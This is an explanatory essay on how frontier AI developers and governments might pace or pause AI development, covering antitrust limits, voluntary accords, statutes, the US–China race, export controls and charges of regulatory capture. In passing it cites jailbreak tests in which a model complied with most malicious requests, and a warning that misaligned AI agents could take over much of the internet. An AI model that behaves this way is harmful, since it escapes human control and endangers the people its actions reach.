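Anthropic made a conditional commitment of a sort in *When AI Builds Itself*, which Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) dates to 4 June. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if someone could verify compliance and other developers at or near the frontier also verifiably held back, as quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead's (2026) analysis for the legal site Lawfare. Like Amodei when he said "we would stop", Anthropic was predicting what it would do, not promising to do it.

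Even firm promises of this type can leave everyone racing. If A will pause once B has paused, and B will pause once A has, both can keep their word without pausing. Somebody has to get them to stop at the same time and then confirm that they have stopped. Anthropic accepts that several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to agree on the same conditions, and that each would need to check the others. They would also need to settle what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Tech Trenches called the June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. That complaint is reasonable as long as no one can verify a pause, because Anthropic's condition can't be met without verification.

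Public appeals have not solved this problem. Felstead recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, presumably because none could be confident that the others would.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a more detailed arrangement:

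1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet defined safety thresholds.

The scheme resolves most of Anthropic's questions about what starts and ends a pause. Another advantage is that developers stop only the work related to the danger. But a developer about to overtake its rivals will still be tempted to ignore the notice, so the scheme's success depends on what happens to developers that ignore it.

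### Paying for cooperation

A coordinator needs money and authority, and no world government exists to provide them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a coordinator that developers would use because they would profit from it. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. Kapelko's "matchmaker" pairs developers that would gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries they don't compete over. Since this cooperation also speeds up AI development, the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the extra expected harm and spends it on alignment research. As that research accumulates, AI becomes safer to deploy, until the race no longer has negative expected value for the developers.

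As an invented example, suppose a deal would bring two developers 20 in total. Arranging it themselves would cost them 12, and a matchmaker charges 6. They get (20 − 6)/2 = 7 each through the matchmaker, 4 each by arranging it themselves, or nothing without a deal, so both use the matchmaker. Once they know each other, they might deal directly and avoid the fee, saving 3 each. Kapelko answers that the matchmaker would exclude them from later deals, so a developer that expects many such deals would lose more than the 3 it saved.

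The fee is hard to set. If the extra expected harm were 15, the correct fee would also be 15, and the developers would save money by arranging the deal themselves, which would speed up the race without funding any safety research. If the harm were 30, the fee would exceed the whole gain. Kapelko assumes that large developers' gains far exceed any reasonable fee. But in his formulas the fee rises with the size of the possible catastrophe, so the scheme works least well when the danger is greatest.

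The proposal would also backfire if the alignment research made AI more capable. Kapelko proves that making the matchmaker bigger doesn't solve this. The proposal is a clever way to fund safety research, but it starts by helping developers go faster and never requires anyone to slow down.

### Why rivals may not be free to agree

Competitors who agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, regardless of the reasons for them. An agreement between competitors to produce less is a standard example. A joint pause looks a lot like this, because the leading sellers of AI would be agreeing not to develop or release new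 products for a time.

Felstead concludes that the legal risk depends on how the pause works. A developer that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. If rivals sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might find it illegal per se. They would be safer if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. Notices, verification and penalties for defectors would make a joint pause work, but they also create legal risk because they are evidence of an agreement.

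Good intentions might not protect the developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from them. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. If customers proved that a pause had cost them $1 billion, the developers could owe $3 billion. A court would also be unlikely to enforce a contract that antitrust law forbids, so a developer that kept to the agreement probably couldn't sue one that broke it.

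In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

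Other officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him their concerns. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman did not want to wait for one either.

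These views are compatible with Felstead's, because discussing safety is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities would need special protection.

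New guidance from the antitrust agencies could set out when they would weigh the benefits of a pause rather than condemn it outright. But developers would still be exposed to state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. An exemption passed by Congress could go further by making a joint pause lawful, though it would not by itself make developers keep to it. Felstead's "cleanest solution" is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that comply with a legal duty are not conspiring, and a statute could also punish those that don't comply. He thought this was the least likely outcome in the near term.

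### The commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

Governments that have become involved have mostly asked companies for more promises. In July 2023 President Biden secured voluntary commitments from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and others joined later. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models' security, to make progress on sharing information, and to develop ways to detect AI-generated content, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

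FedScoop cites a summer 2024 review by MIT Technology Review, which found that the signatories had made progress on testing by simulated attackers, cybersecurity and watermarks for AI-generated content. They had made less progress on reporting what models could do and on giving outsiders ways to report problems. FedScoop adds that companies might have done some of this without a pledge. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The signatories were evidently free not to answer, though declining to comment doesn't show that a company has broken a promise.

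The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor, board oversight and an internal team at each company to check that the monitoring of its models works. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, says the accord goes beyond the 2023 commitments in one respect, because the companies agreed to let outside experts who could raise the alarm into the development process.

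In other respects the accord is weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* finds it less detailed than the 2023 version. Its author used to work on binding agreements with companies alongside CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Government lawyers there would have struck the phrase "we believe each company should", because nobody can show that a company has broken it. The accord ends more firmly, with a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) that the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The signatories also conceded that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

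No agency supervises the accord, but a broken promise could still have legal consequences. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained that the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and that a company may be deceiving people if it publicly commits to something and doesn't do it. The threat is real, since the FTC was already investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive conduct, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

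The FTC's power to act against deception works best when a company says one thing and does another. A company that openly withdraws its promise before acting against it has not deceived anyone about its current plans. The threat of enforcement may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since a precise promise is easier to break.

None of the accord's deadlines has passed, so it is too early to say how well the companies are keeping it. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, but they could meet all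 these deadlines without slowing down.

### Is a law any firmer?

A government can face the same temptations as a company. Suppose a law will stop any developer whose model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. If developers build huge data centres anyway, enforcing the law could leave those data centres idle and put jobs at risk. The government might then relent, as it would if people had built houses on the flood plain. Developers that expect this have less reason to prepare their safeguards in time.

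Some legal instruments are also easy to undo. A president can revoke an executive order about as easily as a company can rewrite its policy. Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order because his team recognised that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", his former adviser Ben Buchanan told Sanger. Trump overrode the order after taking office, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

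A statute is harder to remove. Repeal requires a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. These requirements also make it hard to pass an AI law. Stanton reports that legislation has largely stalled, and that the White House may be unreceptive even to a Democratic Congress. But if a law did pass, the same requirements would make it hard to repeal.

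Repeal is also slow, which helps against temptation. Suppose the company in the invented example faces a pause every year and repealing the law takes a year. On the day of a pause, the company would like to escape it, but lobbying that day could only cancel next year's pause, which the company still wants and values at 2. It therefore has no reason to lobby. A waiver that an official could grant the same day would be much more dangerous, because the company could get it while still tempted. A company's own policy has the same weakness, since its leaders can amend it on the day of a pause.

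The delay doesn't help if the company's preferences have changed for good. New owners who care less about safety, or leaders who fear a rival outside the law, will want to escape next year's pause as well. They will lobby, and they can afford to keep trying. A statute is likely to hold better than a company policy under these conditions:

- Congress writes the main limits into the law itself. If an agency sets them, a company only has to persuade the agency. Amodei's plan leaves the capability thresholds to an agency, which is sensible because nobody yet knows the right values, but it makes them easier to loosen. Congress could let the agency tighten a limit immediately and loosen one only after a long public notice.
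- Someone other than the federal regulator can also act. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further and companies to remain liable for careless harm, so a repeal in Washington would not remove every constraint. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, adds that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, and that judges have let several such lawsuits go forward. Damages come only after the harm, though, and a company could not pay for a large enough catastrophe.
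- The regulator has enough money and expert staff. Biden's order created a small institute to test new models. Sanger writes that it now has a new name and has been a "bit player" in the current debates, while its British counterpart is far larger and more powerful. A law can stay in force for years with hardly anyone to enforce it.
- The penalty exceeds what the company would gain by breaking the rule, and arrives soon enough to matter to the people making the decision.
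- Some organised group would lose by repeal. Developers that have already paid for expensive safeguards might defend the law, because without it their less careful rivals could undercut them. If every developer wants the law gone, its survival will depend on voters and legislators who follow the subject much less closely.

A badly written statute may bind a company less than a precise private arrangement. A law that required only a general risk report might change very little, whereas Anthropic would find it hard to break a 14-day rule if an outsider controlled access to the model. But Anthropic can bind only itself this way, and the arrangement would end with the contract unless Anthropic agreed to renew it.

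## Can the rule work if some competitors are not covered?

An act of Congress could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which are based in China. If only the American companies slow down, the Chinese ones may win, and opponents of a rule often treat that risk as decisive. Adding a third developer to the earlier example shows that this objection is sometimes right, but that a rule can also be worth having when a competitor ignores it.

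### A third developer outside the rule

A and B each get 10 if everyone paces. No rule covers a third developer, C, which always races. As before, each racer causes an expected harm of 3 to every developer and takes business worth 2 from each developer that paces.

- If A and B pace, each loses 2 in business to C and suffers one harm of 3, which leaves 10 − 2 − 3 = 5.
- If all three race, nobody takes business from anybody and each suffers three harms, which leaves 10 − 9 = 1.

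A rule that binds only A and B therefore raises their payoffs from 1 to 5. Binding C as well would raise them to 10, so the partial rule achieves a bit less than half of the possible gain. A and B still need someone to enforce the rule. If B paces, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by pacing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, as it was without C, so an expected penalty above 1 is still enough to deter it.

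C gains the most from the rule. It gets 1 when everyone races and 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 when A and B pace. If C joined them, it would get 10, so it stays out to get 1 more. A and B could threaten to race unless C joins, but carrying out the threat would lower each of their payoffs by 4, and C might not believe them.

Now suppose that A and B lose some amount L, on top of the lost customers, if C gets ahead. They then get 5 − L by pacing and still get 1 by racing, so the rule leaves them better off only if L is below 4. Like the harms, L is an expected loss.

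C could be an American company, because Amodei's law would leave out developers well behind the frontier and one of them might catch up. But Congress could then extend the law to cover it, so L should be small. Congress can't extend the law to a company in China, and the dispute about China is largely about the size of L.

People often add that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models. But in the example, greater harm from C doesn't change the value of the rule. If C's racing did 6 of harm instead of 3, A and B would each get 2 by pacing and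 −2 by racing, so the rule would still be worth 4 to each. C's carelessness is a good reason to want C under a rule too, but it gives A and B a reason to race only if their racing would keep C from being the first to build something dangerous.

### How bad would it be to fall behind?

Amodei thinks L could be very large. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could become able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

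President Trump draws a different conclusion from a similar fear, citing the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom. In September he also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as reported by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If that were literally true, L would be enormous and no national limit could be worthwhile. AI companies have also used the argument about China. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted by Abiri (2025) in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

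Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he criticizes Amodei for not saying which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, or for how long. He argues that a country whose models score well on benchmarks still needs minerals, factories and trained military units before it can build and use drones. In his view, a lead matters when one side can do something that the other can't detect, counter or recover from.

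Anthropic has at least one example that comes close to passing this test. Its policy paper points out that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. But L also depends on how quickly defenders would catch up, which the paper doesn't estimate.

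Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks such advantages are short-lived. He attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race, and says that it rests on three false promises:

1. The first promise is a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
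2. The second is faster innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
3. The third is better national security. He replies that deregulation gives adversaries tools for information warfare, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and finally leads countries to deploy AGI that they can't control.

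Abiri's argument works well against abolishing safeguards that take a developer little time, but less well for pacing, which is meant to slow developers down. The reply about innovation doesn't help a company that must leave its best model out of research for 60 to 90 days. If leads disappear within months, as the first reply holds, a country gains little by racing, but it also can't slow down for long without losing its lead. Abiri's figures date from 2025 at the latest, so we can't use them to judge how large the lead is now.

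### How much time does the American lead buy?

Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In May, Anthropic had estimated a lead of "at least several months" and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". Both estimates come from a company that campaigns for export controls, so an independent measurement would be valuable.

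In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over Chinese developers is larger than Amodei does. He particularly doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further if the Americans slowed down.

In September Amodei wrote that the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gave "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But if democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, the estimated lead of six to twelve months would give them a year at most, and using all of it would leave no margin for error. To get two years, the United States would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and Amodei wants to try both.

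A milder rule would use up the lead more slowly. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set a developer back by at most 30 to 45 days per model. A company that trained two such models a year would lose 60 to 90 days a year. At that rate, it would lose a six-month lead in two to three years and a twelve-month lead in four to six years, if Chinese developers kept up their present pace.

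Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities cheaply. If Anthropic is right, slower progress in America would give Chinese labs less to copy, and the American lead would shrink more slowly than this calculation implies. That would support Mowshowitz's view.

### Could Washington act alone, and in time?

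*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's response to the employees' letter of July, makes the strongest claim for a national rule. The forecasting group defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. It thinks the US government could already require this of American companies "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", though preparation would make pacing less burdensome and more effective.

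One option in the post, as a reader describes it, would allow only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research, a far longer delay than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. The reader worried that capabilities would build up during the delay without real-world evidence about whether the new models were aligned, and that it would be hard to determine when a model's training had ended.

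Another reader of the AI Futures Project post disputed that the government has the legal power. No existing statute mentions frontier training runs. The president's emergency economic powers looked like a weak basis after the Supreme Court ruled, by six to three, that they did not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act is meant to increase industrial production, so using it to restrict data centres would be new. The reader expected a new statute, followed by detailed rules, to take four to six years. Others replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that the executive had already, without any such law, stopped the release of models it considered a security risk.

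These are comments under a blog post, but they identify a real weakness. The AI Futures Project may be right that the task is feasible, since there are few frontier developers and they need large data centres, but an agency would still need the authority to order them to slow down. Delay is also a bigger problem for a national rule than for a global one. If the American lead has disappeared by the time the rule takes effect, L may be much larger than it was when Congress started work.

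### Requests for international limits

If C also paced, A and B would get 10 instead of 5, so they have reason to seek an agreement with it. The third step of Amodei's September plan is to seek such an agreement. He would start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and compulsory testing of powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might come later. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

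Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to turn the pact that Hassabis endorsed into a "Manchester Compact" through Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

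A year earlier, in September 2025, some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had asked for firmer prohibitions. They were among those who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to forbid everywhere. The employees' signatures did not commit their companies.

The United States and China have also begun to talk. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

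| Proposal | Who would be bound | To what | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's narrow agreements | The United States, China and other participating countries | No AI help with biological weapons; tests before release | Outsiders could test released models, but not models kept inside a company |
| Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement | The same countries | Limits on using AI to build its successors | Inspectors would need to see inside companies; no agreed method |
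| Manchester Compact | G20 members that sign | Human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks | Independent experts, whose powers are undecided |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | All governments that agree | Not allowing the forbidden uses and behaviours | The call asked for enforcement but did not design it |
| US–China hotline | The United States and China | Reporting incidents, with no limit on development | Neither side could easily tell that the other had kept quiet |

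The proposals that would slow AI the most are the hardest to check. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have much more trouble discovering whether researchers inside are using a new model to design its successor. American companies already restrict what embedded evaluators can see. Presumably they would be even less willing to admit inspectors acting for China, and Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to admit inspectors acting for the United States.

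Verification tools might help. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues that they could let both countries pace AI development without relying on naive trust, as such tools did for nuclear agreements. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, but it also shows how long the work can take. A reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that the US On-Site Inspection Agency dates only from 1988, after decades of negotiation over weapons whose effects everyone understood.

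The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. This preparation would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on a speed limit, because without it they would have no quick way to check one. The work will need money, and the US centre that tests AI models receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

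Who should be in the agreement is also disputed. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, which criticizes Amodei, argues that if the risks are as large as he thinks, governance can't be limited to one coalition of democracies. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would include more of the countries that an accident would harm, but larger groups usually take longer to agree.

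Burnham hopes to have the compact signed in November 2027, nearly a year after the deadline in the Global Call. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If his estimate is right, the compact would come too late to prevent the first such attack. Trump is another obstacle because he has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

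### Restraint at home and chip controls abroad

Amodei wants to combine limits on American developers with measures to hold back Chinese ones. The United States would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and act against distillation and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying this combination offers "the best of both worlds".

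The case for export controls rests on developers needing chips both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is about the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing, so export controls are central to his plan. He believes a close race makes companies cut corners and governments afraid to regulate.

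In the example, export controls reduce L. Suppose A and B would each lose 20 if they fell behind C, and pacing carries a 30% chance of that. L is then 6, so pacing gives them 5 − 6 = −1 and they would do better to race. If export controls cut the chance to 10%, L falls to 2 and pacing gives them 3, so a national rule that would have harmed them without the controls now benefits them.

Critics object that chip export controls restrict other companies. A ban on selling chips to China binds Nvidia and Chinese developers and weakens Anthropic's rivals, whereas a limit on training would bind Anthropic itself. The controls may still be a good idea, but a company's support for them is poor evidence that it wants limits on its own work.

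The controls might also make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto reports that Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is also critical, and says many American policymakers assume that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

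Anthropic expects the opposite, that China will be more willing to talk about safety if the United States is far ahead. This has some logic, because C has less reason to stay outside an agreement if it no longer gains much by racing. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. But Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line" on them, which would give China little reason to expect relief in return. He also thinks that widening the lead over three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate, which is a long time to wait for someone who fears catastrophic damage within a year.

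Critics of export controls need to show that dropping the controls would make an agreement with China substantially more likely. With the same invented numbers, A and B get 3 if they keep the controls. Suppose, as the critics fear, that the controls rule out any agreement with C. Without them, there is some chance that all three will agree to pace and get 10 each, but if the talks fail, A and B go back to racing and get 1. Dropping the controls is then better only if the chance of agreement is above two in nine, or about 22%. Anyone who thinks China would never accept verified limits, or would accept them even with the controls in place, should keep the controls.

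Amodei has asked Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the measures he backs would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad, tighten restrictions on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI also supports the bills, as does Mowshowitz, though he says he hasn't read them in full. Better tracking might later help verify an international agreement, since inspectors would need to know where the chips are.

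At the beginning of December, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add the three proposals to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. Amodei's proposed limits on American developers were still only an outline. The restrictions on China could therefore become law months or years before any restriction on Anthropic or OpenAI. American companies would then have a more secure lead, but no law would require them to use it to slow down.

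## Are the requests a way to gain advantage over competitors?

Export controls would hold back Chinese developers, and critics suspect that the rules Amodei proposes for American developers would also mostly burden companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI already run many of the tests they want the law to require, and they know the evaluators who would inspect them. They can also afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't. If a law passes, complying may cost them less than it costs their rivals. If it fails, they will still have told the public that their products are powerful enough to need regulation like that for aeroplanes. On this view, they gain in either case, and they can do so without lying, because real dangers strengthen the case for regulation.

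### How a company can profit from its own regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. In his account, firms demand it and politicians supply it in return for votes and money. Suppose a rule brings five companies $200 million each and costs 300 million customers $10 each. The companies will lobby hard for it, while the customers may never hear about it, so it can pass even though customers lose $3 billion and the companies gain $1 billion.

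Stigler listed four favours that an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help against substitutes, and support for fixing prices. His example of a substitute was margarine, which butter producers would like the government to suppress. A company that sells access to a closed AI model might likewise want the government to suppress open models, which anyone can download and run.

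Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more, because weakened rivals lose customers and put less pressure on prices. Anthropic could therefore be willing to accept a burden and still be seeking an advantage.

Moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong, and bootleggers want it because they sell illegal alcohol while the legal shops are closed. The two groups don't need to cooperate, and a politician can defend the ban on moral grounds while still pleasing the bootleggers. In AI policy, one chief executive could have both motives, sincerely fearing the technology and being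 well placed to profit from the rule.

### The same bill for a large and a small company

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, reports and staff, whatever its size. The figures are invented.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of compliance | $20 million | $20 million |
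| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 40% |
| Result after the law | Profit of $1.98 billion | Loss of $10 million |

The small company closes. If half of its customers move to the large one, they bring in $25 million, or perhaps $15 million after the cost of serving them. The large company is still $5 million worse off than before the law. But if two small companies close, it gains $30 million and ends up $10 million ahead. It also recovers the whole cost of the law if weaker competition lets it raise prices by 0.2% without losing customers.

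The result changes if the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The small companies then pay nothing and stay open, and the large one pays $20 million without gaining any customers. A company that wanted to drive out start-ups would therefore want a low revenue threshold or none.

### The charge against AI developers

President Trump's adviser David Sacks has alleged regulatory capture for over a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces the charge to a May 2025 podcast, in which he called the loss of control over AI a legitimate worry but said Anthropic was exaggerating it to serve an agenda. In August 2026 he attacked the plan that Hassabis had published in July. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the industry would fund, and the government would oversee, a body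 that reviews frontier models, at first voluntarily. Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

After Amodei's November essay, he focused on cost. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He thought the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If testing cost $1 million per model, a developer with one large model would pay $1 million, and a firm with forty small ones would pay $40 million. Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, particularly if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

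Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, had made a similar case about open models in July, in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic copies of its drugs and makes that process too expensive for anyone to complete. In his view, only rich companies could pay for independent testing, and suppressing open models would drive out smaller firms that can't afford to train their own. Business customers would then have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. As evidence, he cites Amodei's remark to the Senate that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path".

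In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but thinks an industry should not design its own regulation even if its leaders mean well. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which gives the company a head start. He also expects embedded evaluators to be weak, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and evaluators who earn a fifth of that will sooner or later apply for them. If evaluators were paid the same, the money would probably come from Anthropic's own backers.

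Karpf was a little unfair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei already wanted governments to compel unwilling companies. The November outline goes further by requiring evaluators to come from the government or from organisations it licenses, but it leaves open who would pay them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

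Sacks and Miller fear that a law would burden small companies too much, while Karpf fears that it would restrict large ones too little. Both could be right if the law required a great deal of paperwork but nobody had the will or the power to stop a dangerous model, because start-ups would have to pay for the reports and the leading developers would go on as before.

### Different motives, different rules

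"Regulatory capture" covers several motives, and a company would ask for different things depending on which it had.

| Motive | What the company would ask for | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out new companies | Expensive duties and a low threshold | Start-ups |
| Hobbling open models | Duties that nobody can meet once a model is free to download | Makers and users of open models |
| Freezing a lead | The same limit on every developer's pace | Developers that are catching up |
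| Replacing stricter state laws | A mild federal law that overrides them | People whom the state laws protect |
| Limiting liability | Official approval that protects it in court | People whom its products harm |
| Advertising the product's power | Nothing in particular, since warnings are enough | Customers and investors who believe exaggerated warnings |
| Looking responsible for free | A strict law with no chance of passing | The public, which gets no law |

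### Start-ups and thresholds

Anthropic usually answers the charge about start-ups by saying that the rules it supports exempt them. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that Amodei cites the California and New York laws, whose duties depend on a company having annual revenue of at least $500 million. In November, Amodei responded to the suspicion that he wanted to burden small companies: "This has never been our intent" (quoted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, a hostile 2026 commentary in Hot Air).

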